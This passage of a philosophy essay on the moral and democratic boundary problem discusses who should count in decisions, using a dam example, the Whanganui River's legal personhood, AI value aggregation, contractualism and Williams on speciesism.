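The invented dam raises the same issue. It helps 100 residents and 1,000 fish and frogs but harms 50 people downstream and 2,000 plants, and the gains and losses are the same as before. Suppose every voter follows their own interests and guardians vote on behalf of the animals and plants. The table gives the votes for and against the dam, first with one vote each and then with votes in proportion to what each voter would gain or lose.

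| Who has a vote | One vote each | Votes in proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 100–0, build | 1,000–0, build |
| All humans | 100–50, build | 1,000–1,200, don't build |
| Humans and animals | 1,100–50, build | 2,000–1,200, build |
| All living things | 1,100–2,050, don't build | 2,000–3,200, don't build |

Giving the people downstream an equal vote does them no good, because the residents outnumber them. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, argues more generally that including minorities may change nothing and may even make the majority more hostile to them.

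Weighted votes protect the people downstream, at least while only humans vote, and some defenders of the all-affected principle favour them for this reason. But the weighted result always matches the verdict from adding up everyone's gains and losses, so it too changes whenever the set of voters does. Weighting votes also requires someone to measure the stakes beforehand. Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, warns that if we asked people how much they had at stake, they would exaggerate to get more votes.

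The all-subjected principle looks narrower. A Dane does not have to obey Swedish law, so she would get no vote on Barsebäck. But Arrhenius points out that South African law binds all of us in one sense, since South Africa could prosecute any of us who went there and broke it. Many states also claim the right to punish terrorism or the forging of their currency anywhere in the world. Miller replies that a law we will probably never encounter does not shape our lives, and so does not subject us to a state in the way that matters. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected one.

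The choice between these principles matters for animals. If the state poisons a lake, the all-affected principle could include the trout living there, but the all-subjected principle leaves them out. Valentini distinguishes two ways of being subject to someone: they can force us to act by threatening us with sanctions, or they can issue authoritative commands to us. Trout understand neither threats nor commands, so they aren't subject to the state in either sense.

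Affinity would normally leave the trout out too. But it could include a river if the people concerned regard it as family, as the Māori of the Whanganui do. Valentini thinks shared culture is irrelevant in principle to who should have a say. She grants that it may help show where democracy will work, since people who trust and understand one another find it easier to govern together. Song defends voting within existing states on similar grounds. She argues that democracy needs political equality and some solidarity between citizens, and that both would be hard to sustain if the voters changed with every decision.

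### Goodin's argument and Arrhenius's reply

Robert Goodin accepts the all-affected principle and thinks it leads much further than most people expect. Song describes the argument Goodin made in 2007. Suppose we give a vote to everyone whom a decision *actually* affects. Whom it affects depends on what the voters decide, and what they decide depends on who votes, which is what we were trying to find out. If the town rejects the dam, for example, nothing changes downstream, so the people there didn't need a vote after all.

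To escape this circle, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible outcome of any possible question might affect. Almost every decision of a powerful state could affect people anywhere, so virtually everyone in the world should be able to vote on it. In his later work he proposes a more practical arrangement, in which towns and states would keep control of local matters and a higher tier of government with limited powers would handle decisions that cross borders. Everyone affected would have one vote for that tier's representatives. He expects equal votes to be fair there because a person with little at stake in one decision would probably have more at stake in another.

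Arrhenius denies that the circle exists. On his account, a decision affects you if its possible outcomes differ in value for you. Whichever option wins, the people downstream have 24 units at stake in the choice between building and not building. They should therefore have a say, while someone in Iceland with nothing at stake should not.

This reply works well once the options are fixed, but less well against Goodin's worry about questions that might have been on the ballot. Suppose the town votes only on whether to build a large dam or a small one, and both would dry up the same wells. The people downstream have nothing at stake in that choice, though they would have had a lot at stake if "no dam" had been an option. Arrhenius grants that influence over the agenda is also a form of power that people may deserve. So we need to know who should have a say in choosing the options, and Goodin's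 wide answer is more attractive for that question.

Whelan assumed that people would have to vote on whom a decision affects, which starts the regress. Arrhenius replies that we could settle this without a vote, using a theory of which interests matter and the facts about what each option would do. He points out that utilitarians, similarly, do not decide what well-being is by asking which answer would maximize it. On this view, democracy is a moral ideal about sharing power fairly, and we judge actual voting systems by how close they come to it.

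This ends the regress, but who counts then depends on the theory of interests rather than on the vote, and Ruth and Karl can disagree about that theory as much as they disagree about fishing. If Karl thinks that no interest of a fish is relevant, he can accept the all-affected principle without counting the trout. Arrhenius considers holding one ideal vote on what "relevantly affected" means, which he compares to the imaginary agreements of social contract theory. He says that, intuitively, everyone should take part in this vote, but we would have to know who "everyone" is before we could hold it, even in imagination.

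### Having a vote and being counted

Having a vote is different from having one's interests counted. A baby has no vote, but hardly anyone concludes that its pain doesn't matter. Confusing the two makes the boundary problem look like a more serious threat to morality than it is.

The difference shows up among adults too. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all propose to the same woman. Her decision affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that people can have a say in many ways. He would give the woman a veto and let the suitors send flowers and poems, which she could ignore.

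Valentini thinks that such cases count against any single principle for choosing who decides. She separates who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should choose. A university hiring a lecturer should treat every candidate fairly, but not put the candidates on the selection committee. Their interests matter to *how* the committee decides, but it still should not hire someone because he needs the money most.

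On her account, democracy is one of several good answers to who should decide. Elections and universal suffrage are justified where they promote values such as equality, peace and respect for rights, and other arrangements can be better elsewhere. She tests this on two votes in 2016. As an Italian living in Britain, she was more troubled by being excluded from the Brexit referendum than from the American presidential election, though she thought the American result would affect her more. She had moved to Britain expecting to keep her rights as an EU citizen, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without giving her a say. Britain could also easily have let people like her vote, whereas letting the whole world vote for the American president is hardly feasible.

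This is a more believable account of who should have a vote than any of the three principles alone. But we still have to settle who counts, because if equality and respect for rights justify a voting system, we need to know whose equality and whose rights. A town that cares only about the rights of humans and a town that also cares about the rights of animals could follow Valentini's advice equally well and set up different institutions.

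In practice, those who can't vote depend on the goodwill of those who can. Women could argue, march and refuse to cooperate while men were deciding whether to let them vote. A trout can do none of this, so it can have influence only if a human speaks for it.

### Who speaks for a river?

In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament voted to make the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua, through the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. As a legal person, the river can own property and go to court, as a company can. Under the Act, an office called Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face", does these things on its behalf.

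Two people hold the office together. The Crown (the government) nominates one, and the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other. Scoop's *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (2017) names the first two as Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira. RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* (2021) reports that the government and the iwi jointly appointed Keria Ponga when Turia stepped down.

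Accounts differ over whom the two guardians represent. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* describes them as one representative of the Crown and one of the iwi. The *Whanganui Chronicle* reported that the role represents neither. The two descriptions are consistent if the first refers to who chooses the guardians and the second to whose interests they must serve.

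The guardians speak for the river, promote its health and carry out the functions of a landowner. They also administer a NZ$30 million fund for the river's health, according to another report in the *Chronicle*. The Act did not remove existing private property rights or change rights to the water itself. The guardians can therefore represent the river in decisions about dams and pollution, but they lack the veto that the river had in the invented example.

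In January 2025 Parliament also made Taranaki Maunga, a volcano on the west coast of the North Island, and the peaks around it a single legal person. Eight people speak for the mountain, four appointed by the Taranaki iwi and four by the minister of conservation. They promote the mountain's health and take part in planning for the national park, which is still open to the public.

Humans chose the guardians in both cases and wrote the rules they follow. The same is true of a child's guardian, but a child can grow up and say that the guardian got it wrong, and even a dog can refuse its food. The mountain's eight representatives will never get such feedback, and many philosophers doubt that a mountain has any welfare for them to understand. The iwi can reply that they have lived with the mountain for centuries and regard it as an ancestor. Someone who doesn't share that view can still respect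 the arrangement as a fair settlement with people from whom the Crown took land.

Appointing guardians also requires a decision about which beings get one. In the invented dam example, a guardian for the fish and frogs would vote to build the dam, because those animals would do well in the new lake, while a guardian for the river would vote against it. Even if each guardian did the job perfectly, the result would depend on whom the town had appointed.

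### Can an AI system work it out?

Some researchers hope to avoid imposing anyone's moral views on AI systems by having the systems follow the views of society as a whole. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this hope is largely mistaken, because society has no single view for a system to find. Designers have to make three choices before the process starts:

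- **Standing:** whose values does the system include?
- **Measurement:** how does it find out what those values are?
- **Aggregation:** how does it combine them?

Baum's examples show how much depends on each choice. A self-driving car that learns from its passengers may drive fast, which suits them but causes more pollution for everyone else. If the owner is an environmentalist who drives fast, the car will learn one value by watching her drive and another by asking her how people ought to drive.

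Combining values can fail even when every individual is clear about what they want. Suppose three residents rank the options for the river like this:

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No dam | Small dam | Large dam |
| B | Small dam | Large dam | No dam |
| C | Large dam | No dam | Small dam |

Two of the three prefer no dam to a small one, two prefer a small dam to a large one, and two prefer a large dam to none. Whatever the town chooses, a majority prefers another option. The French philosopher Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Measuring how strongly people feel may break the deadlock, but then someone has to decide how to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

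The best-known proposal of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004. He had in mind an AI system powerful enough to take over the world. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought more clearly and "had grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that fit together, rather than on what people want now. Yudkowsky proposed to begin with all of humankind, because the programmers do not deserve a bigger say than anyone else.

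There is a reasonable case for starting with humans only. We know more about what humans want than about what trout want, and people with very different moral views might accept a process that includes every person. Starting with humans also need not be bad for animals, because the system will protect trout if better-informed people would care about them.

The philosopher Adrià Moret argued in 2023 that the system should include the volitions of all sentient beings from the start. He thinks the reasons for including every human, and not just the programmers, also apply to animals. We can see why by imagining a system that begins with only men. Its designers could say that well-informed men would care about women, and they might be right, but most women would still object to having their interests depend on men's concern for them.

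Moret's proposal makes measurement much harder. To extrapolate what Karl would want, we imagine him with more knowledge and better reasoning. A trout that could follow a moral argument would be so different from real trout that its wishes might tell us little about theirs. But babies can't follow moral arguments either, and few people would exclude them for that reason. Perhaps the system could rely on simpler evidence, such as what an animal avoids. Aggregating wishes would also be difficult, since about 10¹⁹ insects might be sentient. A biocentrist would add that Moret leaves out plants such as the oak, as Hare left out the grass under the bicycle.

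Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because their choices determine *how* the AI would figure it out. A system might later change who has standing, as the men of Oregon did, but the original members would make that change. Baum adds that a fixed moral theory does not avoid the problem. A designer who programs a system to maximize welfare must still decide whether to count future people, animals and the system itself. If AI systems count, someone could make millions of copies of one, and the copies could outvote or outweigh everybody else.

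Baum concedes that following society's views can still reduce how much the designers impose their own. The choice of starting group would also matter less if different groups led to the same answer. If processes beginning with men, with Oregonians and with all humans each ended by counting the same beings, that would be some evidence that the answer does not depend on the chooser, contrary to step 3 of the argument against universal morality. The evidence would be weaker than if some processes began with non-humans, because humans might share a bias. Nobody has run such a process, so we don't know whether the results would agree.

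### Is one policy for everyone impossible?

In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) go further than Baum, arguing that no AI system can satisfy the moral views of every group, however much data its designers collect. If their proof held in general, it would also count against the possibility of a single morality acceptable to all.

In their model, each group *g* judges every action *a* in a situation *c* as acceptable or not. They write *M*ᵍ(*c*, *a*) = 1 if the group accepts the action and 0 if it doesn't. A policy is universally aligned if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. They make three assumptions:

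1. Each group has a consistent set of judgments.
2. At least two groups disagree about at least one action in some situation.
3. The system has to give a substantive answer, so it can't satisfy everyone by refusing to act. They express this formally by requiring that at least one group accepts any action the system might take.

They conclude that no single policy can be aligned with all the groups.

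The conclusion does not follow from these assumptions. Suppose Ruth's friends and Karl's friends ask an AI system to plan a dinner. Karl's friends would accept trout or lentil soup, and Ruth's friends would accept only the soup. Both groups are consistent, and they disagree about trout. The system can still choose lentil soup, which is a substantive dinner that everyone accepts.

The proof needs a stronger assumption. Let *A*ᵍ be the set of actions that group *g* accepts in a given situation. A policy that satisfies everyone is impossible there only if the sets *A*ᵍ share no action. Habib and colleagues seem to have this in mind when they call the groups' views "irreconcilably disjoint", but groups can disagree about one action and still all accept another. They also say that one group with a sharp preference makes universal alignment impossible. But Ruth's friends have about as sharp a preference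 as possible, since they will accept only soup, and the dinner still goes ahead.

Some conflicts do meet the stronger condition. If one group believes damming the river is always wrong, another believes leaving a village exposed to floods is always wrong, and only a dam would protect the village, then no option is acceptable to both groups. The impossibility is real in such cases, but it follows almost immediately, because the condition is already that no action is acceptable to everyone.

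Habib and colleagues' second result starts from this kind of conflict, where each of *N* groups accepts exactly one action and no two groups accept the same one. They say that a system seeking the greatest overall welfare will choose among the actions at random, with probability 1/*N* each. Every group will then sometimes see the system do something the group considers wrong. But if we score a system by the number of groups it can be expected to satisfy, every way of choosing among these actions scores the same, because each action satisfies exactly one group. Always choosing the first group's action does as well as choosing at random, and it fully satisfies that group. The random policy follows only if we also require equal treatment of the groups.

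A third result allows for degrees of approval. Each group gives its favourite action a score of 1 and every other action a low score *ε*, and it is satisfied if the average score reaches a threshold *τ*. Under the random policy, each group's average score is

*ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*N*.

If *ε* is 0.1 and *τ* is 0.5, two groups each get 0.55 and are satisfied, but three groups each get 0.4 and are not. Splitting the difference between many groups can therefore satisfy none of them when there is no compromise they all like fairly well. If all three groups gave some fourth action 0.6, the system could choose that and satisfy everyone.

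Habib and colleagues' practical advice is better than their proof. Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer. If we ask the dinner guests to choose between trout and soup, Karl's friends say trout and Ruth's say soup, and it looks as though either choice will leave someone unhappy. Habib and colleagues recommend also asking people which options they would accept and which they would veto. If we had asked the guests that, we would have learned that everyone is happy with soup.

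Even if the groups share no acceptable action, that only means no policy will please them all. One of the groups may be mistaken, and a morality can bind people who reject it. The model also starts with a list of groups without explaining who belongs on it. Adding a group can never create an action that everyone accepts, and it may rule out the only one left. For example, if a guardian for the lentils joined the dinner, there might be no dish that everyone accepts.

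## Can an impartial observer or a fair contract decide who counts?

At the dinner, Ruth's friends and Karl's friends each judged the menu by their own standards. Philosophers have often tried to settle such disputes by imagining fairer judges, such as an observer who has no side, or a group of people who must agree on rules before they know which side they will be on. If every fair judge would count the trout, the question of who counts would have an answer that did not depend on who was choosing.

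### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick described such a standpoint in *Methods of Ethics*, starting from a single life. A sensible person doesn't care less about a toothache merely because it will come next year, since she is concerned with her life as a whole. He thought we could similarly combine the good of different individuals to form the idea of universal good. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to result in one case. He added that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just at one part of it, and concluded that each of us should give other people's good as much weight as our own.

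This is a good argument against a man who thinks his pleasure matters more because it is his. It helps less with trout, because it doesn't specify whose goods to combine. Sidgwick wrote of the goods of all "human—or sentient—existences", and his reasoning works equally well with either word. He needed one separate argument to exclude oaks, that only conscious states are good in themselves, and another to include trout, that leaving out any being's pleasure would be arbitrary. Karl won't discover either of these by adopting the point of view of the universe, because he has to accept them first to know what he should see from there.

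Sidgwick also admitted that an egoist could avoid the argument by saying only that he ought to pursue his own happiness, which makes no claim about universal good. If the egoist claims instead that his happiness is good absolutely, Sidgwick can reply that an equal amount of someone else's happiness is just as good. Karl could similarly say that humans matter more to *him*, without making any claim about universal good.

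### The ideal observer

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth tried to describe an impartial judge precisely. On his theory, to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can imagine all of them vividly, has no particular interests and no emotions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person.

If a hook hurts a trout, the observer knows exactly how much but may not care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics doubted that anyone should trust the moral judgments of a person with no emotions, who sounds indifferent as well as impartial.

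We could make the observer compassionate, but we would have to decide towards whom. If she feels compassion for every sentient being, she will agree with Ruth, because we designed her that way. If she has the sympathies of a normal person, she will probably care more about dogs than about fish. We could avoid the choice by making her perfectly wise, but then the theory becomes circular, because we would need to know whether trout count before we could know what she would think of fishing.

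The encyclopedia raises a similar problem about patriotism. An observer loyal to her own country is a poor guide for foreigners, but one with no loyalties may be too remote from human life to guide anybody. We can ask the same about loyalty to a species. The entry also says that "every moral agent counts equally" from the impartial point of view. Taken literally, this excludes babies, who are not moral agents. The exclusion was presumably unintended, which shows how easily someone describing an impartial standpoint can decide who counts without noticing.

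### Behind the veil of ignorance

Rawls replaced the observer with an agreement. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides their class, talents, religion and plans in life. They want to do well for themselves, but they can't rig the rules in their favour. Nobody would agree to slavery, for example, if they might turn out to be a slave. Rawls argued that people behind the veil would choose equal basic liberties and would allow economic inequalities only if they benefited the worst off and jobs were open to all on fair terms.

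The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar idea in the 1950s but reached a different conclusion. He supposed that the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone in the society. A rational chooser would then want the highest average welfare. If *D* is the set of beings she might turn out to be and *N* is the number of them, she expects the invented dam to bring her

*V*(*D*) ÷ *N*.

*N* is always positive, so dividing by it can't turn a gain into a loss. Harsanyi's chooser therefore reaches the same verdict as someone who adds up the dam's effects, and her verdict reverses whenever theirs does.

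A more cautious chooser might look only at the worst position she could end up in. Suppose each person starts with a welfare of 60, each fish or frog with 5 and each plant with 3.

| Who she might turn out to be | Average gain from the dam | Lowest welfare, without and with the dam | Both choosers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident | +10 | 60, 70 | Build |
| Any human | −1.3 | 60, 36 | Don't build |
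| Any human or animal | +0.7 | 5, 6 | Build |
| Any living thing | −0.4 | 3, 2 | Don't build |

Rawls intended his principles for a society's main institutions, not for single dams, so the third column shows only how his cautious reasoning would work here. Both methods are fair to everyone behind the veil, but neither determines who should be there.

Rawls decided who is owed justice before the parties to his contract choose any principles. He thought we owe justice to beings who can have a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, and he included children because they will normally develop these abilities. He believed that cruelty to animals is wrong and that we have duties of compassion towards them, but he placed these duties outside his theory because he saw no natural way to extend the contract to animals.

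### Could you turn out to be a trout?

The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer argued in 1979 that the veil should also hide the chooser's species. Someone who might turn out to be a caged hen would judge farming very differently from someone who knew she would be human.

Mark Rowlands defended a similar change in the 1990s, using Rawls's own reasoning. Rawls's veil of ignorance hides people's talents and social class because nobody deserves to be born clever or rich. Rowlands pointed out that nobody deserves to be born human or able to reason either. If undeserved advantages should not influence the rules, the veil should hide species and rationality too.

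The choosers need to be able to reason only while they are choosing, so a fair contract could protect trout even though trout can't negotiate. Similarly, a healthy woman can buy insurance to pay for her care if she develops dementia. She can think carefully now about what would be good for her then, although she may no longer be able to when the time comes.

Hiding the chooser's species from her could change the rules a great deal. If all 10¹⁹ or so insects can feel and Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being any sentient animal, her chance of being human is less than one in a billion. She would make rules mainly for insects, unless human lives contain vastly more welfare than insect lives. Anyone who adds up welfare across species faces the same difficulty, and the veil doesn't reduce it.

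Rowlands's argument also makes it hard to justify counting only beings that can feel, as he and VanDeVeer both do. No being deserves to be sentient, so his principle seems to require the chooser to consider that she might be an oak. Rowlands and VanDeVeer can answer that a self-interested person has nothing to fear from becoming an oak, because nothing would matter to her any more. That is plausible, but Taylor would reply that felling an oak is bad for the oak even if it feels nothing. The choosers can't settle this by looking after their own interests, because they disagree about what an interest is.

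### Rational contractors and trustees

The philosopher Peter Carruthers drew the boundary much more narrowly. In *The Animals Issue* (1992), he described morality as the rules that rational agents would agree on for dealing with each other. The agents choose on their own behalf, so the rules give animals no direct protection. He objected to hiding the choosers' species because the only reason to do so is a prior belief that animals matter, and a contract meant to explain where moral claims come from can't assume a moral claim from the start.

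Babies are not rational agents, so Carruthers needed another way to protect them. He argued that there is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, or between a severely impaired adult and an ordinary one, and that trying to draw one would invite abuse. He also argued that people care so much about their children that rules leaving them unprotected would be unstable. These are good practical reasons, but they make the baby's protection depend on other people's behaviour. If a society could reliably draw the line and parents stopped caring, the contract would not protect the baby.

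Carruthers tested his view on the case of Astrid, who leaves Earth forever in a spaceship and passes the time by throwing darts at her cat. No other person will ever see this or be affected by it. Carruthers agreed that she acts wrongly, but only because her cruelty shows a bad character, an indifference to suffering that could just as easily extend to people. Most of us would think that she also wrongs the cat. His explanation is a version of Kant's and has the same weakness. If the cat's pain gives Astrid no reason to stop, it is hard to explain why her indifference to it is a fault.

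Scanlon's contract leaves more room for animals. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A trout can't reject a principle, but a *trustee* could do so on its behalf. In a 1982 essay, he suggested that it makes sense to justify a principle to a being if the being has a good, its good is similar enough to ours to compare, and there is something it is like to be that being. He thought any being that can feel pain seems to meet these conditions. A trout would then qualify for a trustee if it can feel pain, and an oak would not.

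Suppose Karl proposes the principle "anglers may hook trout for fun". The trout's trustee objects because of the pain, and Karl objects to a ban because it would spoil his afternoon. Scanlon compares individuals' objections one by one instead of adding them up, so the number of trout in the lake doesn't matter. If we assign the trustee's objection an invented strength of 10 and Karl's a strength of 2, the trustee's is stronger and Karl's principle fails.

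Karl can avoid losing by denying that the trout should have a trustee. Scanlon did not rule this out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he left open whether we owe animals a justification or merely have strong reasons not to hurt them. Rawls, Rowlands, Carruthers and Scanlon all describe fair agreements, but the agreements protect different beings, mainly because the philosophers start with different ideas about what an agreement is for.

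### Williams and the human prejudice

All these methods require us to step back from our own position. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) argues that we can't step back from being human and needn't be ashamed of this.

Williams first considers the idea that humans have some definite importance to the universe. Renaissance thinkers could believe this because they believed that God took a special interest in people. Williams thinks the idea makes no sense without a God or some other cosmic judge. He also applies this to pessimists such as Bertrand Russell, who wrote gloomily about tiny human beings in a vast universe. By his reasoning, humans can't fall short of a cosmic standard of importance if there is no such standard.

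Williams concludes that people who put humans first may mean only that humans matter more *to us*, without making a claim about the universe. Critics reply that racists say the same about their own race, and that a preference without a reason is just a prejudice. Williams answers that when racists had to defend themselves, "he's black" was not enough, so they made false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. For example, if we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking what abilities they have.

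When people defend favoring humans by pointing to language, science or culture, Williams asks what these have to do with eating other animals and not humans. If we say that the world is better with culture in it, we are appealing to cosmic importance again. Insects have achievements too, since they have evolved into an astonishing variety of species, and ours don't rank above theirs by any cosmic standard.

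Williams then puts the same question to Singer, who thinks that killing a self-aware being is usually more serious than killing one that is not. Self-awareness might matter because we value it, but Williams replies that we also value being human. If self-awareness matters regardless of what we value, that again sounds like cosmic importance.

This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that listing mental abilities gives their view a stronger basis than Karl's. But the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that a critic of human priority doesn't need a cosmic viewpoint either. Ruth is human, and her concern for trout is a human concern. Williams accepts this, noting that the dictionary definition of "humane" includes compassion for animals, and he thinks we have reasons to extend our sympathies to them. If he is right, Ruth and Karl are two humans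 arguing about human values, and neither can claim support from a cosmic viewpoint.

### An observer who felt everything

Williams also asks what it would be like to be the ideal observer. He considers a simple version, who takes on all the world's suffering equally and wants there to be as little as possible. At any moment that suffering would include every burn, every birth that goes wrong and every animal that another is eating alive. He calls it "an unendurable nightmare", and thinks that anyone who really grasped it and acted on it would destroy the planet. In his view, we can stay sane only because we can't care equally about all suffering.

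Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes replies to Williams from Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu. Both say Williams attacked only negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimize suffering and need not promote happiness. Singer has always counted pleasures as well as pains, and he thinks only an extreme pessimist would expect an observer who felt both to want to end the world.

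Grau answers that Williams surely knew this and chose the simplest version because his point applies to all of them. He compares it to a scene in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* in which Ivan asks his brother Alyosha whether he would torture one small child to death to make everyone happy for ever, and Alyosha says he would not. Grau suggests that a decent person who felt the world's agony might likewise find that no amount of pleasure made up for it.

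Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. If the suffering would drive the observer mad, her wish to end the world is a symptom of her madness, and we have no more reason to trust it than to trust her other judgments. Her madness is a reason not to use her as a guide, but it doesn't commit utilitarians to destroying anything. Grau acknowledges that refusing to create a world is also different from destroying one whose inhabitants want to live. And an observer who took on only human suffering would break down too. So even if the argument succeeds against caring about everything equally, it gives us no reason to limit our concern to our own species.

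### Which side are you on?

Williams ends by imagining visitors from space who are kind, reasonable and much better than us at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our customs. Some humans want to cooperate, and others organize under the slogan "Defend humanity".

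Williams compares the resisters to Basque separatists. We may disagree with people who want to defend their culture, but we understand them, because loyalty to a group is a familiar ethical idea. Loyalty to one's species is the same kind of idea. He thinks the only reason we rarely need to mention it is that no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

In Williams's last and hardest case, the visitors are fair-minded and well informed, and they conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams doubts that someone who opposes the human prejudice could refuse to help them and be sure the refusal wasn't another prejudice. He says the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

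Singer would answer that he is on the side that does what is right, although he thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever decide to remove us. Savulescu says we could resist out of self-interest, even against our moral duty. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams, who asked whether a universal morality could justify resistance.

Some universal moralities can justify resisting the visitors without mentioning species. Regan thought that nobody may kill an individual with rights merely to improve the overall outcome. On that view, humans may resist the visitors, and peaceful visitors could resist us if we decided that the universe would be better without them. Williams's dilemma is serious mainly for people who would sacrifice anyone for a large enough gain.

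The story does show that loyalty to humanity is an intelligible idea, but not that it is a good one. Williams admits this when he mentions the lies and violence that often go with group loyalty. Loyalty to humanity also can't give a universal answer about who counts, because the visitors could be just as loyal to their own species. McMahan's Martian example raised the same problem for other special relationships.

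### Fires, silicon neighbours and racism

In a chapter written with two colleagues, Savulescu returns to the burning building. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, change the example so that the humans inside are permanently unconscious. They think we would then feel much less need to send every available fire engine, which suggests that we were originally responding to people's minds and not to their species. They add two more fires, in which a rescuer can save only one of two beings:

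- **An unconscious human and a kind alien.** The human will never wake up, and the alien can think and feel as we do. Pugh and colleagues believe the rescuer must save the alien.
- **An ordinary human and a kind alien.** Here they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human.

They explain the second verdict by suggesting that humans share a biological and cultural history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. That history might justify some partiality, just as a shared past with a friend does. But it would be a weak reason, and would apply only after we had met our stronger duties to persons of every species. They also worry that this reason might fail under scrutiny, and that favouring humans would then be on a par with racism.

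Savulescu takes the comparison with racism further in the essay that Grau discusses. He argues that racists could have treated race as a basic reason that needed no support, so the difference Williams found is only an accident of history. Species membership depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, which Savulescu considers as arbitrary as skin colour. He imagines that half the people we know turn out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't treat them any differently, he argues, so their biology can't be what matters to us.

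Grau replies that Williams was describing how people think, and that a value can be deep even if we might not have had it. He also argues that "human" in moral arguments is an everyday idea of the kind of being we are and live among, which is older than genetics, and not a biological term. Our silicon neighbours would still be human in that sense.

This is a good answer to the charge about chromosomes. But it makes the boundary of humanity depend on whom we already treat as one of us, and people have often drawn that boundary wrongly. Many slave owners would have said their slaves were not fully human in the sense that mattered. A defender of Williams needs some way to say they were mistaken, and "one of us" doesn't provide it.

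Hopster (2019), in *The Speciesism Debate*, describes another defense of speciesism. Kagan suggests that it may simply matter *whose* pain it is, so that a human's pain counts for more than an equal pain in a trout. Singer calls that a prejudice. But Kagan says that Singer's own line between beings that feel and things that don't also rests on intuition, so neither view seems better justified than the other.

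Hopster doesn't think they are. Singer's principle fits values that most people already accept, such as fairness, whereas a racist could copy Kagan's by claiming that it matters whether a pain belongs to a white man. Hopster also argues that some intuitions deserve less trust because of where they come from. People benefit from believing that their own group matters more, so they would tend to believe it whether or not it was true. This is a reason to distrust Karl's intuition about humans, but it doesn't prove that sentience is the right test of who counts, since an intuition can be free of self-interest and still be wrong.

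### Exclusions that need a reason

Even if impartiality can't determine who counts, it can make exclusions harder to defend. The upper-caste villager might endorse the rule about the well while he knows his own caste, but behind a veil that hides it, he would want everyone to have water. He can refuse to count low-caste people among those he might turn out to be, but then he has to explain why, and they can answer him. Williams considers this an important difference between oppressed humans and animals, because oppressed humans can eventually speak for themselves, while animals will always need people to act for them.

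Trout can't confront Karl, but he still has to reconcile how he treats them with his beliefs about dogs. Loyalty to his species could explain why he would save a person before a trout. It doesn't explain why he protects dogs from hooks but not trout, since neither is human. Saving people first in a fire also doesn't justify hurting an animal for an afternoon's fun, when no human needs rescuing. Williams himself says critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways of treating animals.

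Karl might find a better reason, for example that he has lived with dogs and feels loyal to them. Ruth could then test that reason against other cases, as Bennett suggested.

He can also ask Ruth about the oak. She will say that she leaves it out because it feels nothing, and that she would leave out anything else that felt nothing, including herself in a permanent coma. This reason is clear, and she applies it impartially. A biocentrist will still think it is the wrong reason, and asking Ruth to be more impartial won't show whether it is.

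## Does dependence on a choice make morality relative?

Consistency, votes and impartial observers do not show whether Ruth has the right reason for leaving out the oak. This does not by itself mean that there is no right reason, or that people simply choose whom to count.

That conclusion confuses who states or enforces a standard with what makes it true. Whoever drew the first accurate map of Iceland had to decide which rocks to leave out, but the coast was already there. The offside rule in football, by contrast, was created by the decision to adopt it, so the rule-makers had no existing fact about offside to get wrong. Moral standards also need people to state, teach and enforce them, but that doesn't show whether they are more like maps or more like football rules.

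The failure to settle the matter so far doesn't make morality relative either. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, the philosopher J. David Velleman argues for relativism on the grounds that people have lived by incompatible norms and nobody has shown that any one set is valid for everyone. He accepts that this doesn't prove there is no universal morality. Mathematicians failed for more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which was true all along. Unlike moral philosophers, though, they agreed on what a proof would look like.

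A correct answer can also vary from person to person. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan gives the example of diet. Someone short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy, and someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid it, but either can be mistaken about what to eat.

Philosophers have given four main accounts of what, if anything, makes moral claims true. We can test each account by asking what it implies about a reformer who wants to count beings that her society leaves out. Suppose Ruth moves to a town where everyone else agrees with Karl, and she campaigns to protect fish. Suppose also that Anita, an upper-caste woman in the village with the well, says that low-caste people should be allowed to use it. Most readers will be sure that Anita is right and less sure about Ruth.

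### Realism

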